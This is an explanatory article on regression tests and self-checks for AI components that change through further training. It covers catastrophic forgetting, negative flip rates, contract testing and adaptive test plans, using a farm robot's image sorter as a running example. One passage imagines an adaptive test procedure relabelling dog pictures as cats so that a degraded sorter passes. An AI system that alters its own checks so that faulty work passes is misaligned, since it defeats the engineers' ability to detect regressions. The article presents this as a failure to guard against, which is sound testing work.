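# Self-checks and regression tests for AI components that have learned or adapted

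## What is being checked, and why can learning break it?

A self-check for a learned AI component is a set of stored tests run after the component changes to check whether it still does what it did before. Engineers have long built such checks into ordinary software and hardware. Learned components need them specifically because teaching one something new can destroy an ability that nobody meant to change.

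Suppose a robot carries feed around a farmyard. Its image sorter names the animal in each camera picture, and its path planner uses that name to decide how much room to leave. When the robot left the factory, the sorter could tell cats from dogs. The farm then buys cows and horses, and someone trains the sorter further on pictures of the new animals alone. It now names cows and horses well, but it may no longer recognise dogs, and someone has to test it on pictures of dogs to find out.

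The image sorter is a *component*, a part of a larger system that offers defined *services* to other parts. Its service is naming the animal in an image. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes machine-learning components as trained models that turn inputs into outputs inside a larger system. The extra round of training is an *adaptation*, meaning any change to a component's behaviour after release, whether through further training, learning in use or reconfiguration. If the sorter could name dogs before and cannot now, that loss is a *regression* (unrelated to the statistical method).

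The path planner receives only the name, not the picture, so it cannot catch the mistake. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) deals with this kind of system, in which developers can update several learned modules one at a time, and mentions no earlier work on it in the software-testing literature.

### Tests that run again after a change

After changing a program, programmers re-run the tests it passed before, which are called *regression tests*. They do this because parts of a program depend on one another in ways that people lose track of. For example, a fix to how a program reads dates can break the part that sorts invoices. A test that now fails points to something the change may have broken. When a team fixes a bug, it usually adds a test that would have caught it, so the collection grows over time. On many projects, the tests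 run automatically whenever someone submits new code.

Machines test themselves too. The manual for the Leaf electric car (Nissan, 2023) describes a computer that tests the anti-lock brakes each time the driver switches the car on and moves off slowly. If the computer detects a malfunction, it turns the anti-lock function off and lights a warning lamp. The car still brakes normally, but without anti-lock assistance. A failed lamp would stay unlit, just as it does when the system is working. US rules for vehicles above 10,000 pounds, as quoted by the road-safety regulator NHTSA, require the lamp to light at every start as a check on the lamp itself. They also require the system to store any fault that exists when the ignition is turned off, so that the lamp lights again the next time it is turned on.

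A *built-in test* is a test of this sort that is stored with a component or its user and runs automatically in the working system. The farm robot could carry one made up of a few hundred labelled pictures of cats and dogs, which the sorter must name again after each round of training. The brake computer looks for something that has broken, such as a wire, but the sorter stopped recognising dogs even though nothing had broken and the training had done what it was designed to do.

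### How training on cows can spoil dogs

A neural network keeps what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass through. It uses many of the same weights to name every animal, so adjusting them for cows can also change its answers for dogs.

Suppose a toy version of the sorter has only two weights. It computes a "dog score" from two features of the picture, a long muzzle and horns, each counted as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and returns "dog" if the total is above 0.6. After the first training, the muzzle weight is 1 and the horn weight is 0. A dog scores 1 and a cat scores 0, which are both correct. A cow has a long muzzle and horns, so it also scores 1, and the sorter wrongly returns "dog".

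Training on cows pushes the cow's score down to 0. Gradient descent, the usual method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly its feature was present. Both features were equally present, so the two weights fall by the same amount until they add up to zero.

| | Muzzle weight | Horn weight | Cat's score | Dog's score | Cow's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) |
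| After training on cows alone | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0 |
| After training on dogs and cows together | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cow is now classified correctly, and the cat's score has not changed. The dog's score has fallen below the threshold, even though the training included no pictures of dogs. Some weights work for all three animals, and training on a mixture finds them, but training on cows alone does not steer the method toward them. Real networks behave similarly. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) points out that a network that forgets its first task when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their examples alternate, so a lack of capacity is not the cause.

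By the same account, Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes from new training would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But in 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained simple networks on one set of data and then another, and found that even a little training on the second set caused drastic losses on the first. They called the forgetting "catastrophic" because it was so much worse than anything seen in people, and the term *catastrophic forgetting* is still used.

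Image classifiers show the effect clearly. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) taught a network the ten handwritten digits two at a time, then tested it on all ten. It got 19.89% right, against 98.17% for a network that had seen all the digits together. A network that always recognised the last two digits and never the other eight would score about 20%. With a hundred kinds of object, taught in ten groups of ten, accuracy was 7.71%, against 49.78% when all were taught together. Part of the difficulty was choosing between groups. When given the pair of digits each picture came from, a network with plain sequential training still scored 84.32%, though guessing would then have given 50%. *ACIL* (2026) lists similar results for plain further training, with an accuracy of 0.20 on handwritten digits and 0.18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs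 in ten classes.

Robots and navigation agents can also lose earlier skills as they learn new ones. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a control model for real robot arms on five single-arm tasks in turn. A model trained only on the first task scored 100 out of 100 on it, and one trained only on the second scored 97.5. After the full sequence, the model scored 20 and 0 on those two tasks and 85 on the newest. *C-NAV* (2025) reports a similar gap for an agent that navigates to named objects, with 64.63% success on the latest targets and about 9% on the earlier ones. A check that tested only the newest skill would have missed both losses.

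How far this holds for large pretrained models is less settled. Zhu and colleagues' own robot kept its skills, with an average score of 97.2, once they mixed stored examples of earlier tasks into the training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found near-zero forgetting in simulation with the same remedy, but without the old examples, success on earlier tasks fell by roughly 70 percentage points in one set of tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) avoided forgetting without old examples by combining a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a small set of added weights. Forgetting returned when any one of the three was removed. In language models, *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that the largest models it tested seemed stable because their training was short. With more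 new data, forgetting proved "deferred rather than absent", so a model's size alone is a poor reason to skip the check.

Researchers are still studying what happens inside the network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) argues that familiar explanations such as "interference" and "weight drift" are too imprecise, and the same objection applies to the two-weight sorter. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026) give a more precise account in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*. They split each layer's table of weights into independent directions and picked out those whose strength lay outside the range expected of random numbers. Later training disproportionately changed these directions, and undoing a later task's changes to them reduced the error on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Old and new learning were competing for the same directions, much as dogs and cows competed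 for the muzzle weight.

Some forgetting, however, is only a loss of access. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a language model the biographies of invented people and then trained it on new biographies. In one setup, recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on new facts alone, and later declined slowly. They attribute this to the new facts first pushing all the old representations in one common direction, which hides the old facts without scrambling them. A score taken at a single moment cannot show whether an ability is hidden or erased. The path planner gets the wrong name either way, but the difference matters to the engineer who has to repair the sorter, because a short retraining may bring a hidden ability back. A check run halfway through training may also give a different result from one run on the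 version that goes into service.

### Where the comparison with ordinary software fails

A programmer who edits a program can list the lines that changed and use that list to choose which tests to run. After further training, anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result may be millions of small numbers, and no one can tell from them that, for example, dogs are affected. This difficulty comes from how the component was made. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) explain in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* that engineers write the rules of ordinary software by hand, while in machine learning an algorithm forms them from data. Without a readable list of changes, a tester has to treat every service as suspect after every adaptation.

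There is also no complete specification. Tax software can be checked against tax law, but nobody has written down what makes a picture a picture of a dog, which is why people train networks for the job. Testers instead rely on a *test oracle*, which is whatever is used to judge whether an output is correct, such as a label, a rule, a person or another model. The sorter's oracle is the label on each stored picture, which gives the correct answer only for that picture. Even the handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, allow about 10<sup>1888</sup> different images, while the standard test set holds 10,000. Nearly all of those possible images are noise, but no one has a rule that gives the correct answer for the rest. Many services lack even labels. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* notes that a cheap, automatic substitute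 for judging whether the system succeeded is rarely available.

A single failure is also weaker evidence of a fault in a learned component than in ordinary software. In an ordinary test collection, every test passed yesterday, so a failure today suggests that something has changed. A healthy image sorter already gets some pictures wrong, and even the network that learned all hundred kinds of object together misclassified half of the pictures. Two training runs on the same data can also give different answers by chance. Testers therefore often accept results within a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. Openja and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning libraries in which up to a quarter of the checks worked this way. One misnamed dog proves little about the farm robot, so the tester has to compare error rates over enough pictures for the comparison to be reliable.

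### Same outputs, same accuracy, acceptable behaviour

People who store test pictures often don't specify what they want to test with them. They may want the changed sorter to give the same outputs as the *reference version* (the earlier version used for comparison), to be as accurate as that version, or to still behave acceptably. The sorter can meet one of these aims but not another.

Sameness of outputs is the easiest property to test, because comparing the outputs of the two versions needs no labels. But the test also counts every improvement as a fault, such as when the old sorter took foxes for dogs and the new one does not. An adaptation meant to change some answers could hardly pass. *RiskBlend* (2026) avoids this by counting only negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

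Measuring accuracy requires labels, and accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. An image classifier may label 90 of 100 stored pictures correctly both before and after an update, but have started mislabeling five dogs and stopped mislabeling five cats. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports testing a video model on 506 pairs of clips, with each pair run under four settings. Fixing a fault in the scoring code, without changing the model, moved accuracy from 48.3% to 48.5% but changed the results of 11 tests. Eight of those switched between right under every setting and wrong under every setting. A check that required only steady accuracy would have passed both versions.

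Acceptable behaviour depends on which mistakes matter, and someone has to decide that. Suppose the sorter has learned all four animals and makes ten errors in a hundred, always by naming a cat as a dog. The robot then gives some cats more room than they need. After the next update the sorter still makes ten errors, but now it names horses as cats, and the robot rolls close behind their hooves. The accuracy is the same, but a farmer would reject the update because the new errors are dangerous. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It proposes a frozen set of tests that check for new factual errors, weakened refusals, leaks of sensitive material and worsening bias, so a reply can pass even if every word has changed.

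If a new version gives the same outputs as the reference version on the stored pictures, it is equally accurate on those pictures. Its behaviour may still be unacceptable, because the reference version may never have been acceptable or the farm may have changed. For example, if the old sorter always mistook horses for cats, a new one that matches it on every picture will also send the robot behind horses.

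## How does a component test its own services?

A component often uses its built-in tests to check another component it relies on. On the farm robot, the path planner could hold the labelled pictures and use them to test the image sorter, because the planner steers wrongly when the sorter mistakes a dog for a cat.

This arrangement, *built-in contract testing*, comes from the European Union research project Component+. *Component+ methodology* (2002) states that its purpose is to check each pair of connected components when someone assembles and installs a system. The project dealt with software built from ready-made parts. A supplier can test a part thoroughly in its own laboratory, but it may still fail at the customer's site, where it has to work with unfamiliar parts and compete with them for memory and processor time.

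### The client tests the server

A *client* is a component that requests a service, and a *server* is the component that provides it. *Built-in Contract Testing in Component-based Telecom Applications* (Gross, 2003) treats the rules between the two as a *contract* that sets out each one's rights and obligations. The software platform usually enforces only the form of the contract. It can confirm that the sorter takes a picture and returns a word, but not that the word is right. Built-in tests check what the server does and, in an extended version, how quickly it does it.

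The method adds a *testing interface* to the server and a *tester* to the client. The testing interface is a set of extra operations that put the server into a known state or report its current state. Without them, a test might fail only because of something that happened before it began. The tester is a separate piece of software that holds the test cases. It requests services in the ordinary way, then uses the testing interface to check whether the server ended up in the right state.

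Gross works through an example, the Resource Information Network, which lets a program on one computer ask about the condition of another, such as how much memory it has free. The program hands its request to a network client, which passes it to a network server on the other machine. The server passes it to a plugin that reads the memory, and the answer returns along the same route. The network client's tester holds three test cases for the server:

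| Starting state | Call | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered | Register the client | Registered, with the client added |
| Registered | Process a request | Still registered, with the request processed |
| Registered | Close the connection | Not registered, with the client gone |

For the first case, the tester makes the normal registration call and then checks through the testing interface whether the client is registered. If it isn't, the server has broken its contract. Gross considered adding an operation to force a component into the registered state, but left it out because the normal registration call already did this.

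The other connections have testers too. The network server calls the client back to deliver answers, so it has a tester for the client. It also has one for the plugin. The program that needed the memory reading has its own tester, which requests total memory, available memory and several other figures. Gross advises engineers to decide which connections need testers by estimating how likely they are to replace the components. By that standard the image sorter needs a tester, because every round of training in effect replaces it.

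Any tests a server contains check the components and the computer it depends on, so none of this is pure self-testing. The sorter would test the camera, for example, and the planner would test the sorter. The advantage is that the tests match how the client uses the service. Gross calls a speed test of the whole network "completely meaningless" if it ignores the client's pattern of use. The speed tester therefore starts from the client's own sequences of calls and searches for the slowest ones with a *genetic algorithm*, which recombines and mutates its best candidates.

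A client's tests can also be too narrow. If the planner leaves the same amount of space for cats and dogs, its tests don't need to distinguish them. Those tests could then miss a regression that affects a second client, which counts the farm's dogs. A stored test set for a shared component should therefore include cases from every client.

A learned component also has a kind of state that the Resource Information Network did not have. If the sorter learns while in use, it may learn from the test pictures, so the test would change the sorter it is measuring. The sorter's testing interface should be able to turn off learning, clear any memory of recent pictures and report which version of the weights is loaded.

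### Making a change trigger the tests

Gross's testers run when someone installs or replaces a part. *Architecture Support for Runtime Integration and Verification of Component-based Systems of Systems* (González, Piel and Gross, 2008) extended the method to systems whose parts can join or leave while the system is running. In its framework, ATLAS, each component has a list of tests that its surroundings must pass. A change in those surroundings marks every test on the list as pending, even tests that have just passed, and the component cannot start again until all of them pass.

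One experiment used a coastguard display that shows ships on a map. A monitoring component checks the ships' radio messages and puts a warning beside any ship whose transponder seems faulty. The experiment replayed a week of messages from the Dutch coast, many of them duplicates because several shore stations had picked up the same broadcast. The display had two tests for its monitor, one for giving the right warnings and one for handling duplicate messages correctly. The first monitor passed both.

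But in use, that monitor applied the radio standard so strictly that it filled the screen with warnings. The team replaced it with a more lenient one and rewrote the first test to match, but kept the duplicates test. The new monitor failed that test because it didn't handle duplicates the way the old one had. The team moved the old duplicate filter into a separate component in front of the new monitor, ran both tests again, and let the system restart once they passed.

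This is a regression in ordinary software, and the unchanged test caught it. González and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept, and a person still had to start the tests and choose the repair. They suggest saving time in larger systems by rerunning only the tests that exercise the changed part. That would be risky for the sorter, because nobody can tell from its new weights which animals it will now sort differently.

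*Autonomic software* reconfigures itself while running, for instance to recover from a failure or improve its performance. Because the system makes the change itself, it also has to start the tests. In *A self-testing approach for autonomic software* (King, 2009), the machinery that already manages these changes also runs the tests, measures how much of the code they exercise, times them and evaluates the results. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino, Braione, De Angelis and colleagues, 2021) reports that King's built-in tests check a change before the system finalises it. The system can therefore still refuse the change when the results come in.

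The tests have to cover more than the part that changed. In *Safe Runtime Validation of Behavioral Adaptations in Autonomic Software*, King, Allen and colleagues (2011) argued that earlier methods missed faults at other levels of the system because they checked each change only locally. They ran regression tests across the whole system, in order of the dependencies between its parts, and tried the method on a self-managing communication program. On the farm robot, a similar sequence might test the sorter alone, then the sorter and planner together, and finally a complete drive past a dog.

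King built self-testing into three applications and found the approach flexible. Reusing existing software limited the development work and the slowdown. King, Allen and colleagues (2011) also compared three such applications in *A Comparative Case Study on the Engineering of Self-Testable Autonomic Software* and described the engineering difficulties and benefits. These studies are good evidence that engineers can build self-testing into a running system, but weaker evidence that it would catch forgetting, which can damage a service without visibly changing the system's structure.

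Automation also makes human mistakes more dangerous. *An Integrated Self-Testing Framework for Autonomic Computing Systems* (2007) warns that if someone gives the system the wrong goal, it may pursue that goal with disastrous effects on the components it manages. Training the sorter only on cows was such a mistake.

### Testing a copy or testing in place

A system can run its tests on the component in service or on a copy. *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field*, by Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino, calls the first *online* testing and the second *offline* testing, even when the copy runs in the working system. Stevens, Parsons and King proposed testing autonomic systems on copies of the resources those systems manage. Bertolino and colleagues list other work by King under in-place testing.

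Testing in place exercises the real component in its real surroundings, but it can have real effects. A test of a car's crash system must not fire the airbag, and a test of a medical database must not leave invented readings in a patient's record. Pausing normal work during the test avoids some of these problems but delays everything else. Testing a copy avoids them but takes extra memory and computing time, and a faithful copy may need copies of the components it depends on. ATLAS used copies in the coastguard experiment, but its designers expect that very large systems will have to test some parts in place because some resources cannot be duplicated.

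For an image sorter, testing a copy is usually the better choice, because its weights are a file that is easy to copy and labelling a stored picture does not move the robot. The old version can keep working while the new one is tested. Bertolino and colleagues describe an earlier design for embedded systems, by Lee and Sha, which runs an original component alongside its upgrade and restores the original if the upgrade misbehaves.

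The tested copy must match the version that will go into service. Engineers often round a network's weights to fit a small chip, and the rounded version may give different results on a few pictures than the workstation version. The test should therefore use the rounded weights and, if possible, the robot's own chip. If the robot has enough memory for only one version at a time, it can test the new version in place while parked, as long as it keeps the old weights in storage.

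### When the tests themselves go out of date

A stored test describes the component and its surroundings as they were when someone wrote the test. *Towards Change Propagating Test Models In Autonomic and Adaptive Systems*, a dissertation on self-adapting software, points out that removing a component can leave behind tests that no longer apply. It proposes linking a model of the tests to a model of the components, so that a change to one updates the other. Judged against updates a developer worked out by hand, the method was highly accurate when components were removed. Added components are harder to handle because testing them requires working out what they should do, and the results for them were promising but less firmly established.

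The requirements can change even when the component does not. *Towards Practical Runtime Verification and Validation of Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Tamura, Villegas and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an online shop that renegotiates its promised response times while running. Under the new terms, the longest wait for premium customers must be 90% of the limit for regular ones. A stored test with the old limit would pass a system that broke the new promise. The paper adds that a self-adapting system can reach states that nobody foresaw at design time, so the original tests may not cover them.

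A new camera on the farm might make every picture bluer, or the farmer might buy a dog of a breed missing from the stored pictures. The sorter could then pass every test on the stored pictures and still fail in the yard. Silva and colleagues argue that tests used in the field should adapt, and they cite Bertolino and colleagues' conclusion that test oracles should adapt as well as test cases.

In *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Fredericks and Cheng present Proteus, a framework that lets a system test its own services. They tried it on a simulated network that keeps copies of data on many servers and rearranges its connections when links fail. An engineer chooses in advance which tests apply to each arrangement. Proteus runs those tests after each rearrangement and then determines whether to change any of them.

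It first scores how closely each measurement matches the value that the test expects:

relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| ÷ |expected + variance|

The engineer sets the variance so that the relevance score stays between 0 and 1. Suppose the expected storage on a server is 100 gigabytes, with a variance of 20, but disk damage has left only 60. The relevance score is 1 − 40/120, or about 0.67. Fredericks and Cheng set the pass mark at 0.75, so the test fails.

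Proteus then checks a separate *utility function*, which measures how well the network is meeting the goal behind the test. If the test failed but the goal is still met to some degree, Proteus treats the test as out of date and searches for a better expected value, perhaps near 60. If the test failed and the goal is not met, the fault is real and the network must rearrange itself. If the test passed but the goal is not met, the network rearranges itself and Proteus also marks the test for adjustment. If the test passed and the goal is met, Proteus stops running the test until the next rearrangement, which saves time but could miss a fault that appears in between.

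Of the 36 tests in the experiment, 7 checked safety conditions or other requirements that must always hold. Proteus ran these tests in every round and could not alter their expected values. If one of them conflicted with the utility function, Proteus was to alert an engineer.

In 50 simulated trials, Proteus ran significantly fewer tests than a fixed plan written by hand, and fewer of them were irrelevant or contradicted the utility function. The simulation took about two thirds longer with Proteus running, averaging 23.0 seconds compared with 13.8 seconds with the testing code removed. Memory use did not differ significantly.

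These results give little evidence on whether adapted tests find more faults. Proteus counts a test as irrelevant when the measured value is far from the expected one, so moving expected values closer to measured ones in itself tends to lower the number of irrelevant tests. Fredericks and Cheng acknowledge that they measured relevance, not fault detection. They also assume that every utility function is correct. If one is wrong, Proteus may adjust a sound test to agree with it.

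### What may change without spoiling the test

Suppose someone applied the same method to the farm robot without exempting any tests. After training on cows, the sorter labels forty stored examples of dogs as cats, and the test fails. The robot has delivered all its feed and hit nothing, so the utility function detects no problem. The adaptation procedure therefore treats the test as out of date and changes the forty labels to "cat". The sorter will now pass the test as long as it keeps mistaking dogs for cats.

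Adjusting the expected disk capacity was reasonable because the disk had become smaller, but the forty animals are still dogs, whatever the sorter calls them. A label may change only for a reason independent of the sorter's answer, such as a person noticing a labelling mistake. The owners may also decide they want different behaviour, as the coastguard team did when it asked for fewer warnings.

Other parts of the test can change more freely. The farm can add pictures of cows, take new pictures with the new camera, or run the test more often. It can retire the cat pictures if clients no longer need cats named, but not because the sorter has started to fail them. Whenever the set changes, the farm should also run the revised test on the old version of the sorter. Otherwise a harder set could look like a regression, and an easier one could hide a loss.

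It also helps to change the component and its tests at different times. If a training run and a new test set are ready together, the new sorter should first be tested on the old set. The coastguard team could trace the failure to the new monitor because one of its two tests had not changed.

### Tests for the chip underneath

Engineers also build self-tests for hardware faults into the chips that run neural networks. Such a chip multiplies inputs by stored weights in many small circuits, and a damaged circuit can give a wrong product. The test feeds in a known input and compares the output with what a healthy chip would produce. Ahmed and Tahoori showed in 2023 that a single, specially built input could be enough for networks running on arrays of *memristors*, devices that store each weight as an electrical resistance. Their test checks for a shift in the distribution of the network's outputs.

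This chip test would not detect that the sorter could no longer recognize dogs, because the chip may still multiply the new weights correctly. Training also changes the correct output for the test input. If the test keeps the old expected output, it may report a fault after a good update. If someone recalculates the expected output from the new weights, the test can pass even when training has made the sorter worse.

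The robot needs both kinds of test. The chip test should come first because a broken circuit can make the sorter fail its picture test, and retraining would then be the wrong repair.

### A full cycle for the image sorter

Suppose the farm has trained its sorter on horses and wants to know whether the sorter can still tell cats from dogs. The stored set holds 200 pictures of each. A supervising program on the robot could run the check as follows.

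1. **Freeze the candidate.** The program stops all learning and saves the new version, including its weights, its settings and the code that prepares each picture. It computes a *checksum*, a short number that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file. The old sorter stays in service as the reference version. If the sorter learns continuously, the learning takes place in a separate copy, and the program freezes that copy at set intervals. Otherwise the version that finishes the test might not be the one that started it.

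2. **Verify the test set and the harness.** The *test harness* is the code that feeds in the pictures, collects the answers and computes the scores. The program confirms by checksum that nobody has changed the pictures, the labels or the harness, and then tests the chip. Next it runs the reference version on a few pictures and compares the answers with those in its log. If they differ, something other than the new training has changed. Finally, it tests a dummy sorter that answers "cat" every time, which ought to fail every dog. Like the brake lamp that lights at every start, the dummy shows that the warning itself works. If any of these checks goes wrong, the cycle stops without a verdict on the candidate.

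3. **Run the old and new versions.** Both versions name all 400 pictures on the same hardware, with the same picture preparation and with learning switched off. The program clears any memory of earlier pictures before each run and saves every answer, not just the totals. If the answers vary from run to run, it repeats the test and keeps all the results. The horse pictures form a separate test of the new skill, since the reference version never learned to name horses.

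4. **Compare case by case.** Suppose the reference version gets 380 pictures right and the candidate gets 378. The totals look almost the same. But the candidate has corrected 14 old mistakes and made 16 new ones, and 15 of the new mistakes are dogs. Those 16 are negative flips, and dividing them by all 400 pictures gives a *negative flip rate* of 4%. The program lists them by animal and saves the pictures so that a person can look at them.

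5. **Decide.** An *admission gate* is a rule, fixed before the test, that accepts the candidate, rejects it or defers the decision until there is more evidence. A sensible gate would look at the 15 lost dogs as well as the two-picture drop in the total. How strict it should be depends on the harm each mistake could do. Until the gate accepts the candidate, the reference version keeps working. On acceptance, the program installs the exact file that took the test, checks its checksum again and keeps the old version in case the farm needs to go back to it.

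6. **Log the result.** The program records both versions, the test set, the harness, every answer, the decision and the name of anyone who overrode it. The next cycle needs this record in step 2. It also lets an engineer see losses that build up over several updates, such as two more dogs each time, which might look harmless if each version were compared only with the one before. For the same reason, the farm should keep the original factory version and test it again now and then.

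The supervising program starts a new cycle after any adaptation, including a change of settings that involves no training. It should also start one when the surroundings change, such as when the farm fits a new camera, even if the sorter's weights have not changed. The question of who can be trusted with the test includes where the pictures and the program should be kept and whether the sorter could influence its own results.

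## What does a fixed set of images show after an update?

The update to the farm's sorter cost it correct answers on 4% of the stored pictures, which was its negative flip rate (NFR). Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, set out this measure for image classifiers, and researchers still use it. They define it as

NFR = (1/N) × Σ 1(old answer = label and new answer ≠ label)

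N is the number of test images. The term 1(…) equals 1 if an image meets the condition in brackets and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums these values over all N images.

### Counting the flips

Take a set of 1,000 images on which accuracy rises from 90% to 91% after an update. The two versions' answers might compare like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
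| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 40 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 3%. The accuracy gain is the difference between the two kinds of flip, here 10 images. Ten corrections with no new mistakes would give the same gain, and so would 90 corrections with 80 new mistakes. (Whether 40 against 30 is more than chance is a statistical question for later.)

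A less accurate model can produce more negative flips, which makes raw rates hard to compare between test sets. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide the rate by the rate expected if the two versions made mistakes independently. In the example, the old version is right on 90% of images and the new one is wrong on 9%, so independent mistakes would produce a rate of 0.90 × 0.09, or 8.1%. The observed rate of 3% is about 37% of that.

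Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use a different denominator. They count only the cases that the old version got right, so 30 out of 1,000 would become 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. A test log should include the denominator.

The engineer must also decide how to count an answer of "not sure". *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the negative flip rate to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions about images. The added training can only replace an answer with an abstention, so every negative flip in that study is a correct answer withheld. On the farm, a sorter that declines to name a dog might make the robot stop, which is safer than treating the dog as a cat but still delays the feed. It makes sense to count withheld answers separately from wrong ones.

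### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Negative flips appear even when nobody has tried to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in the random weights from which training started. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Both networks were 78.3% accurate on the validation images, which training does not use, but they differed on 10.4% of those images. If each network alone was right on half of that 10.4%, replacing one with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

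This happens because many settings of the weights give about the same average error but fail on different images, and nothing in the usual training procedure makes a second run end at the same setting as the first. Replacing AlexNet, an early design, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced 3% negative flips. In another test, even two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model to recognise plants and animals had a negative flip rate of 7.77%.

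Updates to text models also cause negative flips. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned the language model BERT with different random seeds to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Average accuracy was 86.03% for both the old and new versions, yet 4.17% of the cases were negative flips. On a similar task with pairs of questions, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of the cases were negative flips, about eight times the gain.

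These results suggest a useful control. The farm could retrain the old sorter on its original pictures from a different random start and count the flips. If that alone produced a flip rate of 3%, a rate of 4% after adding horses would be weak evidence that training on horses caused the flips, and the engineer would know to look for another cause.

The stored set needs easy pictures as well as borderline ones, even though a small change should affect the borderline ones first. Yan and colleagues found that flipped images tended to be ones the networks were unsure about, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from the rest. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *ELODI*, trained several networks to tell Labradors from French bulldogs and found two kinds of negative flip. Some pictures had been close to the boundary between the breeds, but others had been far from it and crossed because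 their scores changed a great deal. Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence did not fully explain negative flips in language models, and explained less as the tasks got harder.

Making a network smaller also changes which images it gets wrong. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The smallest plain network had about 22,000 weights and the largest had 4.7 million. Both networks misclassified only 35% of the images that at least one of them got wrong. If the small network had made all of the large one's mistakes plus others of its own, the figure would have been 42%. If the farm shrinks its sorter to fit a cheaper chip, the large version's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the small version's.

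### Training a new version to keep the old answers

*Distillation* trains one network to imitate the outputs of another. Using it on an update would make the new version resemble the old one, but it would also copy the old mistakes. Yan and colleagues' *focal distillation* puts more weight on the images that the old version got right. It adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = Σ [α + β × 1(old answer = label)] × distance(new scores, old scores)

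The scores are the numbers that the network computes for each category before it picks the highest. The main experiment used α = 1 and β = 5, which gives a weight of 6 to a picture that the old version got right and a weight of 1 to any other picture. Training therefore penalizes the new version more for moving away from a correct answer than for moving away from a wrong one.

Yan and colleagues tested this by training the same small design, ResNet-18, twice on ImageNet. The penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new network's overall error from 30.29% to 30.47%. On the 50,000 validation images, that is about 2,000 fewer negative flips and about 90 more errors in total.

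The rate depended on how the images were weighted. Ordinary distillation, which weights every image equally, gave a rate of 3.90%. When the new network imitated the old one only on images the old one got right, the rate was 5.25%, perhaps because the new network then saw too little of how the old one behaved. Raising β to 20 gave a rate of 6.94%, which is worse than no treatment, and increased the overall error to 33.55%.

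The negative flip rate fell further, to 1.70%, in the *ensemble* experiment, where the old and new versions each averaged the scores of 16 separately trained ResNet-18 networks. The overall error was about 26%. However, each version had 187 million weights instead of 12 million and had to run 16 networks on every image.

Zhao and colleagues explain why averaging works. Part of each network's scores depends on chance in its training, and averaging *m* networks reduces the variance of that part in proportion to 1/*m*. Two large ensembles of the same design therefore give nearly the same scores and hardly ever flip. If the designs differ, so do their typical scores, and the flip rate levels off above zero as the ensembles grow. Their method, ELODI, trains a single network to imitate such an ensemble. For an update from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50, it produced 29% fewer negative flips than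 earlier methods. The farm would still have to train the whole ensemble, but the robot would need to run only one network.

A low flip rate is not enough to recommend an update, since an exact copy of the old version has a flip rate of zero but corrects none of its errors. The engineer should also measure flips on images not used in training. Xie and colleagues, for example, applied their version of the penalty to training examples and reported flips on separate ones.

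### When the update adds categories

Learning new categories, as the farm's sorter had to do with new animals, is a harder case. Yan and colleagues trained an old network on 500 ImageNet categories and a new one on all 1,000, then tested both on images of the original 500. The negative flip rate was 8.05% when nothing was done to reduce it. Focal distillation lowered it only to 7.07% at best, and ensembles to 6.72%.

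Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute much of the difficulty to shrinking *margins*. An image's margin is the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the others. If the sorter gives a picture of a dog a score of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", the margin is 2. After the farm adds cows, the same picture might score 4 for "cow". The margin would then be 1, and a smaller disturbance would be enough to flip the answer.

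Training tends to spread the categories out so that the closest ones are as far apart as possible. Adding categories leaves less room for each. New categories can also disturb what the network has learned about similar old ones. In an illustration with ten categories, Ricci and colleagues found that adding dogs interfered with the network's recognition of cats.

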